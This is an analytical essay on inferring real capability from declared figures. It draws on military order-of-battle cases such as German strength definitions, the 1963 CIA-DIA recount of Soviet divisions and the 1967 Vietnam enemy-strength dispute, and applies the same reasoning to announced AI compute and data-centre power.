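# Inferring real capability from declared forces, unit lists, compute and model inventories

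## What a declared count says and what it leaves out

Armies announce how many divisions, soldiers and tanks they have, and artificial intelligence (AI) developers announce the gigawatts of electricity behind their data centres, the chips they have bought and the models they offer. These are declarations, meaning figures or lists that an actor states about itself to the public, a treaty partner, a regulator or its own superiors. Outsiders usually want to know the actor's capability, which is what it can accomplish at a given task, under given conditions and within a given time. Military intelligence staffs have long worked on inferring capability from declared forces, and people who study AI developers now face much the same problem.

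The U.S. Army's *ATP 2-01.3* (2019), a manual on studying an opponent before an operation, warns that a staff leaves its own side open to surprise if it misses a capability, and wastes time if it plans against capabilities the opponent lacks.

### Orders of battle

An order of battle lists an armed force's particular units, such as the 59th Infantry Division, with their structure, strength, location and equipment. A table of organisation and equipment sets out the people and equipment that any unit of a given type should have, and the total is the unit's authorised strength. A unit's actual strength is what it has on a given day, and an analyst who knows only its name and type knows only the authorised figure. According to Armchair General, a military history magazine, staffs normally draw up an order of battle at 100 percent strength and then have to correct it as losses mount.

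The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Analysis* (1990) sorts what an analyst needs to know about a force under nine headings:

- composition: which units exist and how they fit together
- disposition: where they are, how they are deployed and where they are moving
- strength: people, weapons and equipment
- tactics, including the doctrine behind them
- training, of individuals and of whole units
- logistics: supply, transport and maintenance
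- combat effectiveness: the fighting quality of the unit
- electronic technical data, such as the characteristics of radios and radars
- miscellaneous data, including unit histories and the personalities of commanders

The 2019 manual has eleven headings. It replaces logistics with "support and relationships", drops training as a separate heading, and adds capabilities and limitations, current operations and historical data. A published list of divisions covers composition and perhaps part of disposition and strength. Such a list leaves out much of what determines combat effectiveness. The 1990 manual mentions the quality of leaders, the condition of weapons, morale, health and time already spent in combat.

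Knowing how formations are composed lets an analyst infer some units that are not on the list. A Soviet motorised rifle division had three motorised rifle regiments, which seldom fought apart from it. An analyst who identified one new regiment could tentatively add a whole division to the count and look for the rest of it nearby. The regiment was evidence that the division existed, but not of how fully it was manned. For that reason, the record card that the U.S. Army prescribed in 1990 has room for both a unit's wartime establishment and its current effective strength, and the peacetime order-of-battle book marks units that form only on mobilisation. Cadre divisions are close to that case, since a small core staff maintains them in peacetime and reservists fill them when war comes. Western estimates of the Soviet army during the Cold War depended heavily on how analysts counted such divisions.

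### Several true strengths for one army

Even an honest, current headcount can have several correct values, depending on who is counted. The German army of the Second World War used several definitions of strength at once, which Panzerworld's *German Unit Strength Definitions* reconstructs from archival orders. At the start of the war, units reported two figures on the 1st, 11th and 21st of each month. Ration strength (*Verpflegungsstärke*) covered everyone the unit had to feed or pay for. Battle strength (*Gefechtsstärke*) left out medical personnel, stretcher bearers, the baggage train and the staffs of regiments and higher commands. Ration strength included soldiers on leave in 1939, but an order of October 1942 excluded them and also counted prisoners of war and non-German auxiliaries. A historian who compared the two years without knowing this would read the whole difference as a change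 in the army, when part of it came from the new definition.

In April 1944 the high command issued a longer scheme. The table shows the figures that twelve divisions and one battle group of Army Group H reported on 1 November 1944.

| Term | Whom it counts | Army Group H |
|---|---|---|
| Actual strength (*Iststärke*) | Everyone the unit supports, including people on leave, on loan to other units, or wounded or sick within the past eight weeks | 63,022 |
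| Day strength (*Tagesstärke*) | People physically available that day, including those on loan from other units | 55,336 |
| Battle strength (*Gefechtsstärke*) | The fighting subunits and their direct support, such as drivers of combat vehicles, without supply trains and repair sections | 33,240 |
| Fighting strength (*Kampfstärke*) | People available for actual combat | 27,581 |

The entries for fighting strength add up to 26,581, which differs from the stated total, so either the total or one entry is wrong. All four numbers are true, and a little over two-fifths of the enrolled soldiers could go into combat.

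No fixed ratio converts one strength figure into another. The 59th and 719th Infantry Divisions had almost the same actual strength, 4,797 and 4,630, but the 59th had 2,240 soldiers available for combat and the 719th had 1,393. The 59th's day strength was also higher than its actual strength, because it had borrowed more people than it was missing. A low share of fighters doesn't prove that a unit is in poor shape. A 1944 infantry division at its full authorised strength of 12,407 had a fighting strength of 6,708, or 54 percent, by design. It is more useful to compare a unit's fighting strength with its authorised fighting strength. The 363rd Volksgrenadier Division had 82 percent of its authorised headcount but only 66 percent of its authorised fighting strength. Panzerworld regards this pattern as normal, since combat troops are more likely to be wounded than people in the rear. As a result,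 overall headcount tends to make a unit that has been in action look stronger than it is.

Adding up returns also hides imbalances. A German unit could have too many officers and too few non-commissioned officers, but when staffs combined the returns for higher headquarters, they reported only the net difference.

### Readiness and capability

Readiness is how soon and how fully a unit can carry out its assigned mission. From July 1944, German divisions in combat had to submit a weekly report that ended with a judgement of their readiness. The grades were I (fit for any attack), II (fit for attack with reservations), III (fit for defence) and IV (fit for defence with reservations). The grade accompanied the counts of battalions, guns and batteries but was not calculated from them.

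A capability statement goes further and ties the force to a task. *Intelligence Estimate*, a template for American joint staffs, requires the writer to state what the enemy can do, where, when it can start and finish, and in what strength. "The enemy has nine divisions" would not be enough. In one of the template's examples, the enemy can defend its present position immediately with seven infantry divisions, two supporting tank divisions and sixteen artillery battalions. Another gives the number of hours specific reinforcements would need to reach specific places. Because aircraft contribute only when they fly, the template includes the number of sorties the enemy can fly at first and the number it can sustain, as well as its aircraft inventory.

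### From a listed battalion to a usable one

A battalion on a declared list matters in a fight only if it exists and has enough people and working equipment. It also has to be available, which rules out units in refit, in training or committed to another front, and it has to be effective against the opponent it will meet.

Suppose a country lists 100 battalions. If 90 percent of them exist, 70 percent of those have enough troops, and 60 percent of those are available, the count falls to 90, then 63, then about 38. Equipment shortages would lower it further.

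The calculation is sound as long as each percentage refers to the battalions left over from the step before. Often an analyst instead has percentages for the whole force, taken from different reports. Suppose 70 percent of the 90 existing battalions are adequately manned, which makes 63, and according to a separate source 60 percent of the same 90 are available, which makes 54. Multiplying the percentages gives 38 usable battalions, but this is right only if manning and availability are independent. If every available battalion is also adequately manned, all 54 are usable. If the overlap is as small as it can be, 27 are, because 63 and 54 together exceed 90 by 27. The same two percentages fit any number from 27 to 54. The share of battalions that are both manned (M) and available (A) is P(M) × P(A | M), where P(A | M) is the availability rate among manned battalions. Multiplying P(M) by P(A)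 uses the rate for all battalions instead. An army that sends its people and spare parts to the same favoured formations will have a larger usable core than this simpler product suggests.

The percentages can also all be wrong in the same direction. If the source is too optimistic and all three true shares are ten points lower, 24 battalions remain. If all three are ten points higher, 56 remain. An analyst who expects the errors to cancel out will give a range that is too narrow.

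Effectiveness against a particular opponent cannot be expressed as a percentage. The same anti-tank battalion may be decisive against armour but of little use against infantry in a city, so estimating effectiveness requires a scenario.

### From announced gigawatts to useful compute

AI developers use the same chips for training, inference and the experiments that precede a training run. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal parameters on large amounts of data, and inference runs the finished model to answer users' requests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its compute, or computing capacity, in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training. A developer's total compute therefore does not show how much it can put into its next model.

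Chips differ, so analysts need a common unit. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a fleet as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same on-paper speed in 8-bit arithmetic. One H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second, so Amazon's Trainium2 chip, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about 0.66 H100e. The unit has the same weakness as a table of organisation, because it records what the hardware should do at its peak and leaves out memory, networking and software.

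Developers often declare electrical power instead of the number of chips. If a company says only "100 megawatts", it could mean IT power, which is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, or facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI allows for facility power between 1.1 and 1.7 times IT power, so a site with 100 megawatts of facility power could hold about 59 to 91 megawatts of computing equipment.

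Announced compute still has to be installed, made operational, allocated to the laboratory and used well. The gap between announced and installed compute can be very wide. OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States years early, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* notes that it had contracted three of the ten within the previous 90 days. Contracted capacity may be built later or not at all. Epoch AI (2026) therefore lists current and projected IT power separately in its ranking of data centres.

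A company has to install the chips it receives before it can use them. The cloud company CoreWeave has described an installation time of about three months, which it later cut to weeks. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months after delivery. The operational share, which is the fraction of a company's chips that are installed and running, therefore drops when the company buys quickly.

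Allocation matters most for laboratories inside large companies. Google owned roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but it also rents chips to outsiders and runs its advertising and search on them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.6 million of the total to Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* argues that most AI compute across the industry probably goes to something other than the leading laboratories. A list of owned chips can also understate a laboratory's compute. It would make OpenAI and Anthropic look negligible, because they own very little hardware and rent nearly all they use.

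The DeepMind estimate also shows one way to handle shares that move together. It relies on guesses about the laboratory's share of Google's cloud capacity and its share of Google's internal capacity. The model draws the two shares with a correlation of 50 percent, so a high guess for one tends to come with a high guess for the other. This makes the resulting range wider and a better reflection of the uncertainty. The model leaves out the last step, how well a laboratory uses the chips it has, and so counts idle chips as compute in use.

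### Why declarations mislead

Many declared counts appear false only because definitions differ. An army's strength can mean ration strength or battle strength, and a data center's power can mean IT power or facility power. Similarly, an estimate of a developer's compute can correctly include or exclude the chips that serve its models to customers through a cloud company. Anthropic pays for those chips, while OpenAI did not under its arrangement with Microsoft before 2026. Whether they are included changes the estimates for the two developers by around 10 to 25 percent.

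A figure that was correct when declared can also be out of date. OpenAI's declared power roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, a six-month-old figure is more than 40 percent too low. An old troop count from an army that is losing people will be too high. For this reason, the 1990 U.S. Army manual calls for a date on the information in every order-of-battle book.

A declared count can also mislead through what it omits. Inspectors distinguish correctness, whether what an actor declared is true, from completeness, whether it declared everything it should have. The German Army Group South reported an actual strength of 175,781 on 1 September 1944 and a fighting strength of 30,060, or 17 percent of the actual strength. But some combat units had not yet reported, and Panzerworld warns that including them would probably have raised the fighting strength disproportionately.

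The 1990 manual describes armies that deliberately hide which unit is which by using code numbers, cover names or false vehicle markings. It adds that these systems become a good source of information once analysts have worked them out.

Those who declare a count may have reasons to overstate or understate it. A government may exaggerate its army to deter an enemy or reassure an ally, a commander may do so to hide neglect, and a company may inflate its figures to impress investors and customers. A mocking Futurism report cites a memo in which OpenAI boasted of 30 gigawatts by 2030, at a time when many American data centre projects faced delay or cancellation. A government may also understate its forces to prepare a surprise or stay under a treaty limit, a commander may do so to get replacements, and a developer may understate its capacity to avoid alarming regulators or spurring on rivals.

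The source's motive alone is not enough to tell which way a figure is wrong. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making a competitor look small, and Epoch AI calls the estimate potentially biased and allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. But Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year, which suggests a fleet even smaller than OpenAI claimed. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference.

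## Unit lists and organisation tables in the recount of the Soviet army

In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 175 active army divisions and could add 125 more within 30 days. In 1963 a joint team from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) discarded the earlier estimates and recounted. It found between 115 and 135 divisions, including 22 to 45 cadre divisions with few soldiers. Better evidence and real cuts in the Soviet army each explain part of the drop, but much of the original error came from analysts' assumptions about what a Soviet division contained.

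### How a list of units becomes an estimate of strength

Analysts who cannot see an army's personnel records start by identifying its units, using captured documents, defectors and foreign officers who watch barracks and exercises. They sort the units by type and find or reconstruct the table of organisation for each type. Then they multiply the number of units of each type (N) by the authorised strength (T) and, for a peacetime army, by the manning rate (m), which is actual strength as a share of authorised strength. The total for a peacetime army is N₁T₁m₁ + N₂T₂m₂ and so on through the types.

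The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Ground Forces Facing NATO* (1969) gives about 10,000 people for a full Soviet motorised rifle division and about 8,000 for a full tank division. A hypothetical army of 100 motorised rifle and 50 tank divisions would therefore have 1.4 million soldiers in its divisions at full strength. With the same list of divisions, it would have 980,000 at 70 percent manning and 490,000 at 35 percent.

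Errors in the three terms affect the total differently. If an analyst mistakenly lists one division, the total is too high by one division. An error in the organisation table or the manning rate makes the total for every division of that type wrong by the same proportion, and identifying more units will not correct it.

Unit counts become too high when units disband but analysts keep them on the list. A single prisoner or document can establish that a division exists, but showing that it has disbanded takes much more evidence. Bird and Bird, in *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces*, a study released with a large set of declassified documents, report that American analysts had little opportunity to confirm that many units known from Stalin's time still existed.

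Organisation tables go out of date when an army reorganises. In the mid-1950s Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer spying for the CIA, supplied tables for Soviet divisions. The Soviet army reorganised in the early 1960s, and in 1963 analysts had nothing as good for the new divisions. In 1969 the CIA still had no official Soviet table and had to reconstruct one, mainly from the divisions it could observe in East Germany.

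Manning levels were the hardest to estimate. Military attachés could judge roughly how full a barracks was, but reservists in training or a second unit on the same site could mislead them. Defectors gave fairly reliable accounts of the small units they had served in but seldom knew more. In East Germany, Western observers could sometimes count the soldiers in a small unit as it moved by road. However, the Soviet army kept its divisions there unusually full, so the best-observed divisions were a poor guide to the rest.

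In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter that cites his own 1990 article on Soviet force levels, Raymond Garthoff calls the estimate of about 175 line divisions "probably sound" for the 1950s. The agencies had assumed that those divisions were on average at 70 percent of full strength, but later work put the average at about half that level. By this account, the agencies had the number of divisions roughly right but overestimated the number of soldiers in them by about a factor of two.

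Another mistake is to treat one army's division as equal to another's. A Soviet tank division had half as many people as an American armoured division, and a motorised rifle division had slightly more than half as many as an American mechanised division. Soviet divisions also had about half the motor vehicles and a smaller share of support troops, but about as many tanks as similar American divisions. Counting divisions one for one overstates how many soldiers and how much support the Soviets had, while comparing only headcounts makes Soviet armour look weaker than it was.

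### The recount of 1963

The 1962 national intelligence estimate on Soviet theatre forces, an agreed judgement of the American intelligence agencies, relied on contributions from the Army and the new DIA. It had already moved away from a single total, listing about 80 combat-ready divisions and 65 that needed substantial augmentation before they could fight. After 30 days of mobilisation, it projected about 100 combat-ready divisions and 125 less well prepared ones.

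Early in 1963, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, wrote to John McCone, the head of the CIA, that he could not understand how the Soviet Union could have so many well-trained and well-equipped divisions when the United States "could not afford even half that number". McNamara also wanted a lower figure for a policy reason. He was trying to get NATO to build up its non-nuclear forces, and he complained that the estimates were making allies and many Americans despair of ever having enough.

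His request led to the joint CIA-DIA team, which was told to ignore all past positions and determine how many divisions the Soviets actually had. The team had two sources that earlier analysts had lacked. Satellites had begun photographing military installations in 1960 and had covered the whole country by 1963. The pictures were poor, but they let analysts confirm for the first time that most of the division-sized units existed. The other source was Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet officer who passed secret documents to the West until his arrest in 1962. He had supplied material on how the army planned to mobilise and on its units' peacetime readiness. The team combined the two sources as it went through the army division by division.

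| Estimate | Divisions in existence | After 30 days of mobilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | 175 active | 125 more, 300 in all |
| 1962 | About 80 combat-ready and 65 needing augmentation | About 100 combat-ready and 125 less well prepared |
| Joint study, 1963 | 115–135, including 22–45 cadre; possibly as few as 100 or as many as 150 | No basis for 125 additional divisions |

The team expressed high confidence in a range of 115 to 135 divisions. The 1962 total of 145 lies outside that range but inside the wider one of 100 to 150, so the two estimates do not differ greatly on how many divisions existed. They differ much more on how many the Soviet Union could add. The team found no evidence that it could form a second army of 125 divisions. Cadre divisions could still join a later stage of a war, but they were already in the total, so an analyst who added them on mobilisation would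 count them twice.

Subtracting the cadre divisions from the total leaves between 70 and 113 divisions with more than a skeleton staff. The result is 93 if the low total goes with the low cadre count, and 90 if the high total goes with the high one. A division with more than a skeleton staff may still be far from combat-ready, so these figures neither confirm nor refute the 1962 count of 80 combat-ready divisions.

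The Soviet ground forces did shrink in the early 1960s, so the fall from 175 to about 125 divisions does not measure how wrong the older figure was. Bird and Bird recount that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced troop cuts of 300,000 in January 1958 and 1.2 million in January 1960. If Garthoff is right about the 1950s, many of the missing divisions had once existed, and American analysts had been slow to remove them from their estimates.

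McNamara asked for a second joint study, which ran through 1967 and 1968, on how well the divisions were manned, equipped and supplied. With sharper satellite pictures, analysts could judge a division's equipment from its vehicle parks, but they made less progress on its manpower. In 1969 the CIA was still very uncertain about the peacetime strength of combat support units inside the Soviet Union and about how supply was organised above division level.

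By 1969 the CIA's total had risen to 155 divisions. This was more than the 1963 team had thought possible, but the Soviet Union had been building new divisions opposite China in the six years since. The groups of divisions that the 1969 report lists alongside its total add up to only 117, so analysts had apparently not assessed the rest in the same detail.

### What an argument from resources can rule out

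McNamara based his objection on a comparison between the force the Soviet Union supposedly had and what such a force would cost the United States. He did not rely on any new observation of the Soviet army. Alain Enthoven, an economist who headed the Systems Analysis Office under McNamara, developed the argument with K. Wayne Smith in chapter 4 of their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971).

In a later interview, Enthoven explained the argument by comparing soldiers per division. The Soviet army had about two million soldiers and supposedly produced 175 divisions, or about 11,400 soldiers per division. The American army had about one million and produced 16, or about 62,500 per division. The U.S. Army told his office that it needed 30,000 people in Europe for each division force, meaning a division together with its supporting artillery, engineers and other units, and 45,000 in wartime. Soviet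 divisions were considerably less than half as large, yet the charts policymakers used implied that one Soviet division was worth one American one.

If an army has N divisions and each requires c in people or money, then N × c cannot exceed the available resources R. A large N and a large c may each be possible alone but impossible together. The inequality cannot show which of the two is wrong.

By the CIA's 1969 figures, the argument still rules out 175 full divisions after allowing for the small size of Soviet divisions. A combat-ready field army of three to five divisions had 35,000 to 55,000 people, or roughly 11,000 to 12,000 per division including the army's own support troops. In East Germany, support at the next level up added 50,000 to 60,000 people for 20 divisions, or up to 3,000 each. A fully manned Soviet division with its support thus took about 14,000 people. At that rate,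 175 full divisions would need 2.45 million soldiers (not counting schools, depots and headquarters), which is more than Enthoven's figure for the whole Soviet army.

Sixteen American division forces of 30,000 would take up 480,000 people, a little under half of the U.S. Army. If the Soviet army put the same share of its people into divisions and their support, it could support about 70 full divisions. This figure is rough because it applies an American share to the Soviet army and uses measurements from 1969, but it is fairly close to the 80 combat-ready divisions of the 1962 estimate.

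The same calculation does not rule out 175 divisions at 35 percent manning, which would need about 860,000 people even if support units shrank only in proportion. A limited budget does not rule them out either, because a country can have many divisions if it equips them cheaply, as the Soviet Union did. One division on the Chinese border still had Second World War-era tanks in 1968, and some divisions inside the country had no armoured personnel carriers at all. After eight years of production, the T-62 made up only about a fifth of the tank inventory. Of 54 line divisions that the CIA assessed in the western and southern Soviet Union, 38 were each short of between 800 and 1,300 of the 2,300 or 2,400 major items of equipment in a full division. The CIA concluded that Soviet planners cared more about having many divisions than about modernising them quickly or keeping them all at a high standard.

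Several other things limit what an outsider can infer from cost:

- The same division can cost different amounts in different countries, because conscripts are cheaper than volunteers and one country may expect less training or less comfort.
- Old equipment may cost little to keep, so this year's budget does not limit the stock that an army has built up over decades.
- A cadre division costs little until the army mobilises it, so a peacetime budget says little about the size of the army in wartime.
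- The resource total is itself an estimate. Garthoff notes that American intelligence underestimated the growth of Soviet military spending in the mid-1950s, and a ceiling calculated from a figure that is too low will exclude forces that exist.

The argument therefore justified ordering a recount but could not replace one, and the evidence against the extra 125 divisions came from searching for them.

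Enthoven proposed counting soldiers, guns, tanks and other weapons instead of divisions. By this method, he found that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had about the same number of soldiers in central Europe, and that NATO had as many or slightly more worldwide. The joint study still found the Soviet army larger in many respects than NATO's ground forces. The two findings are compatible because Enthoven counted all personnel in both alliances. Equal numbers of soldiers would not prove equal fighting power, and Enthoven said that NATO's forces were badly organised, deployed and supplied for a conventional defence.

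According to Garthoff, analysts preferred high figures because they considered it prudent to lean towards the worst plausible case, since an underestimate might bring defeat and an overestimate would only lead to more defence than was needed. Enthoven disagreed. In American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, an interview from the 1980s, he argued that the inflated count had left NATO weaker, because governments that thought the situation hopeless did not bother to improve their conventional forces. This matches what McNamara complained of in 1963. Enthoven also suspected that the count had emboldened Khrushchev, who could see that the Americans felt weak, but this is a guess about Khrushchev's thinking.

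### Khrushchev's soldiers and his missiles

In January 1960 Khrushchev declared that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 people and that he would cut them by a third. The American estimate at the time was 4,325,000, not counting about 400,000 border and internal security troops. Some CIA analysts thought Khrushchev might be telling the truth, and Allen Dulles, then the agency's director, ordered a special estimate.

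The American Army, Navy and Air Force each estimated the personnel of their Soviet counterpart, and the combined total was even higher than before. CIA analysts then pressed the services to justify their numbers in detail, which they often could not do. The Navy had concentrated on ships and the Air Force on aircraft, and both had greatly overstated the number of personnel. The Army knew the units well but had weak evidence on manning outside East Germany. The estimators also drastically cut the figures for secondary items such as coastal artillery. In May 1960 they concluded, with all the services agreeing, that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct". The earlier American estimate had been about 19 percent higher.

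A few years earlier, American estimates had been too low instead of too high. Soviet forces grew from less than 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then fell back to around 4 million by the late 1950s. American estimates in the early and middle 1950s stayed between 4 and 4.5 million, which was well over a million too low at the peak and too high by the end of the decade.

Khrushchev was much less truthful about intercontinental ballistic missiles, which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. His government implied that it had massive numbers of them. Penkovskiy told his Western contacts that the Soviet Union had deployed none in 1960 and 1961. Garthoff puts the number in 1961 at four. American estimators had forecast in December 1957 that there might be 500 by mid-1961, so the difference between none and four hardly matters.

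Garthoff blames that forecast more on a lack of information and the habit of assuming the worst than on Soviet boasting. He says the shock of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 made both problems worse. Soviet engineers also stopped testing the missile for a long period in 1958–59, and the U.S. agencies disagreed about why. Air Force intelligence took the pause as a sign that the missile worked and was being deployed. Analysts at the CIA, Army and Navy correctly thought the missile had unsolved problems. The Soviet Union had decided to wait for a better one.

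The two histories give different weight to the evidence that ended the scare. Bird and Bird, who write about the value of secret human sources, stress Penkovskiy's reporting. Garthoff gives most of the credit to satellite photographs from 1961. Satellite photographs and the reports of a spy with access to senior officers are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, so together they were more convincing than either alone.

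The agencies meanwhile underestimated the missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to level off at 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it eventually built 709. Garthoff attributes this largely to American estimators assuming that Soviet planners shared their priorities. The estimators regarded Europe as a secondary theatre for nuclear weapons, while Soviet leaders saw American and NATO nuclear forces close to their borders. An analyst who discounted every Soviet missile figure because the intercontinental estimates had been too high would have made this error worse.

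### Who counted as the enemy in Vietnam

The American dispute over enemy strength in South Vietnam in 1967 was mainly about whom to count. North Vietnamese regulars and the organised units of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, clearly belonged in the total. The insurgents also had village guerrillas, supply personnel, political organisers and a part-time militia whose members defended their own hamlets. The militia included many women, old men and teenagers, often without firearms, but it also laid mines and booby traps.

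The American military command in Saigon told the press that enemy strength was about 299,000. CIA analysts thought the number was around 500,000, and Sam Adams, who had studied captured enemy documents for the agency, argued for nearly 600,000. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, warned in a cable that including the militia would raise the published total to between 420,000 and 431,000. He feared that reporters would mistake the difference for sudden enemy growth and doubt the command's claims of progress. As with the German army's strength figures, changing the definition of who counted could alter the total by more than 100,000.

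The agencies compromised in a national estimate that November. It gave about 118,000 regular troops, 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas and 35,000 to 40,000 administrative personnel, for a military total of 223,000 to 248,000. It listed 75,000 to 85,000 political organisers separately and gave no number for the militia. The enemy therefore appeared to have shrunk from the 299,000 published earlier, although that older total had included political organisers and militia.

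At the end of January 1968, communist forces launched the Tet offensive, attacking most of South Vietnam's provincial capitals and its largest cities. This showed that they could still coordinate a major attack across the country, which the command's public optimism had given Americans little reason to expect. Common estimates put the attackers at around 80,000, which was possible under either the command's or the CIA's estimate of total communist strength, so the offensive did not settle how many people they had. It also revealed little about the size of the militia, because most of the attackers came from regular units and guerrillas, which the command and the CIA both already counted.

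The CIA and the command failed to agree again later in 1968. In 1982, a CBS television documentary accused the command of suppressing the higher figures. General William Westmoreland, who had led the command, sued for libel but withdrew the case in 1985 before the jury reached a verdict.

Whether to count the militia depended on what the estimate was for. Militia members added little to an assault on a city, so a commander preparing to defend Saigon could reasonably leave them out, but an official estimating how many people the government would have to defeat or win over to control the countryside had to include them.

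## Vehicles, firing ranges and serial numbers as physical indicators

Satellite photographs showed a Soviet division's vehicles but not its soldiers, and in 1969 the CIA still had only tentative conclusions about manning. The CIA's *Peacetime Posture of Warsaw Pact Ground Force Divisions* (1972) described how to estimate manning from indicators, which are observable things that stand in for a quantity nobody can observe directly. The analysts relied mainly on the vehicles and heavy weapons at a division's bases and the firing ranges where its small units trained.

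Allied economists had similarly estimated German tank production during the Second World War from the serial numbers on captured equipment. After the war they could compare their estimates with German records, a check that the CIA's analysts could not make in 1972.

### Why the CIA rejected NATO's categories

NATO sorted Soviet divisions into three categories, which the CIA summarised as follows.

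| Category | Manning | Equipment | Available for combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 75–100% | Unspecified shortages | Within 1 or 2 days |
| II | A little over 50% on average | Larger unspecified shortages | Within 7 days of the start of mobilisation |
| III | About one-third | Larger shortages still, also unspecified | Generally "within some weeks", some possibly in one week |

Category I included both divisions that could fight immediately and divisions that first had to call up as much as a quarter of their personnel. Grouping them implied that a 25 percent shortfall mattered little in combat, which the CIA doubted.

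The analysts also objected to including availability times. How soon a mobilised division reaches the front depends on distance, transport and its place in the war plan. Soviet planners might hold some stronger divisions in reserve, so some cadre divisions could fight before some better-manned ones. The categories therefore mixed a forecast of Soviet intentions into what should have been a description of divisions in peacetime. The forecast also seemed to contradict accounts from people who had served in Soviet cadre units, who said the units were supposed to fill up with reservists in 24 hours and usually took 36 to 48 hours in exercises.

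The categories were also hard to apply. They referred to shortages without specifying them and left out training facilities, so an analyst with a photograph of a barracks had nothing to compare it with.

Later evidence gives NATO's 75 percent threshold some support, because the Soviet army apparently used a similar one. The CIA's interagency memorandum *The Readiness of Soviet Ground Forces* (1982) cites a Soviet source whose tank company counted as "ready" when it had crews for 70 percent of its tanks. Another source described his artillery unit as combat-ready at about 70 percent strength. A unit at that strength may still fight much less well than a full one.

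### Measuring equipment

Secret Soviet papers that Penkovskiy supplied in the early 1960s mentioned units "up to strength", at "reduced strength" and in "cadre form". They did not define these levels in numbers or show how many divisions were at each. The CIA needed a full division for comparison to find out.

The analysts closely studied two Soviet divisions in East Germany, using photographs from low-flying aircraft. They counted about 2,450 major items of equipment in the motorised rifle division and 2,300 in the tank division. The count included self-propelled and towed items, such as tanks, trucks, field guns and two-axle trailers, but excluded recoilless rifles and mortars smaller than 120 mm. The analysts used these totals as the standard and expressed every other division's equipment as a percentage of the total for that type of division.

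The CIA based its lower limit for a full division partly on four Soviet divisions in Hungary. They had 200 to 400 fewer vehicles than the divisions in East Germany, and most of the missing vehicles were cargo trucks, but the CIA believed that they too would fight without mobilising. It therefore accepted 85 percent of the standard as combat strength.

When a division's holdings are given as a percentage of its standard equipment, a truck counts as much as a tank, and a division has far more trucks. In the CIA's 1969 figures for a full motorised rifle division, about four-fifths of the major items were not tanks, armoured personnel carriers or artillery. About 1,000 items, or 40 percent of the standard, had no civilian equivalent. A division at 60 percent might therefore have all its tanks and lack only vehicles it could requisition from civilian owners. The CIA reasoned that a division below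 40 percent probably lacked some tanks and artillery as well.

In 1969 the CIA also estimated that a division needed at least 800 essential military items and 300 trucks, or 1,100 items in all, to mobilise and deploy quickly. A motorised rifle division at 40 percent of the standard has 980 items and a tank division has 920, so both would fall short.

The Soviet standard applied only to armies that organised their divisions as the Soviet army did. A Czechoslovak division at full wartime strength was about 80 percent as large as a Soviet one, so an analyst who used the Soviet standard would wrongly report a shortage of one-fifth.

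### Firing ranges and the three groups

The CIA tested the method on 53 divisions, more than 65 percent of those in the western Soviet Union. One of them, a motorised rifle division at Minsk, had 95 percent of the standard equipment. The other 52 had between 25 and 75 percent, with no obvious cutoff for dividing them into groups.

The analysts then looked at the training facilities in each regiment's garrison and local training area, particularly the small-unit tactical firing ranges. They again used the Soviet divisions in East Germany as the standard. The CIA regarded training activity as a significant sign of manning, and a regiment with few soldiers has little use for a full set of ranges. Trucks are weaker evidence of manning, because an army can store them for reservists.

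With both indicators together, the divisions fell into three groups:

- The Minsk division had nearly all its equipment and a full set of ranges.
- Another 28 divisions had 40 to 75 percent of their equipment. Of these, 25 had a full set of ranges and 3 had 75 percent of one.
- The remaining 24 had 25 to 55 percent of their equipment. In this group, 21 had half the standard number of ranges, two had a quarter and one had none.

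The CIA matched these groups to the levels in Penkovskiy's papers and used human sources to attach manning figures to them.

| Class | Estimated manning | Training facilities | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat strength | Full or nearly full | 100% | 85–100% |
| Reduced strength | 50–75% | 75–100% | 40–75% |
| Cadre strength | 10–30% | Up to 50% | 25–55% |

A tank division with 60 percent of its equipment and a full set of ranges would have about 1,380 of 2,300 major items and belong in the reduced-strength class. The CIA put a full tank division at 8,500 people, so this one should have 50 to 75 percent of that, or about 4,250 to 6,400.

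A division with 40 to 55 percent of its standard equipment could be either reduced strength or cadre. In the CIA's list, 30 of the 53 divisions fall in that overlap, so the CIA classed them by their firing ranges. The only two motorised rifle divisions in the Baltic Military District, at Kaliningrad and Gusev, each had 55 percent of the standard equipment, but the CIA classed one as reduced strength and the other as cadre. A full motorised rifle division has 10,500 people, so the estimate is about 5,250 to 7,900 people for the reduced-strength division and about 1,050 to 3,150 for the cadre division. Misidentifying a few firing ranges could therefore change the estimate for a division by several thousand people.

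### How well the evidence supported the manning figures

The evidence was best for cadre divisions. Human sources put five of the 24 at between 10 and 25 percent of wartime strength and described four more as cadre without giving a figure. They also gave figures of 15 to 30 percent for four divisions that the analysts could not fully assess from photographs. No source described a division with nearly full equipment and training facilities as cadre.

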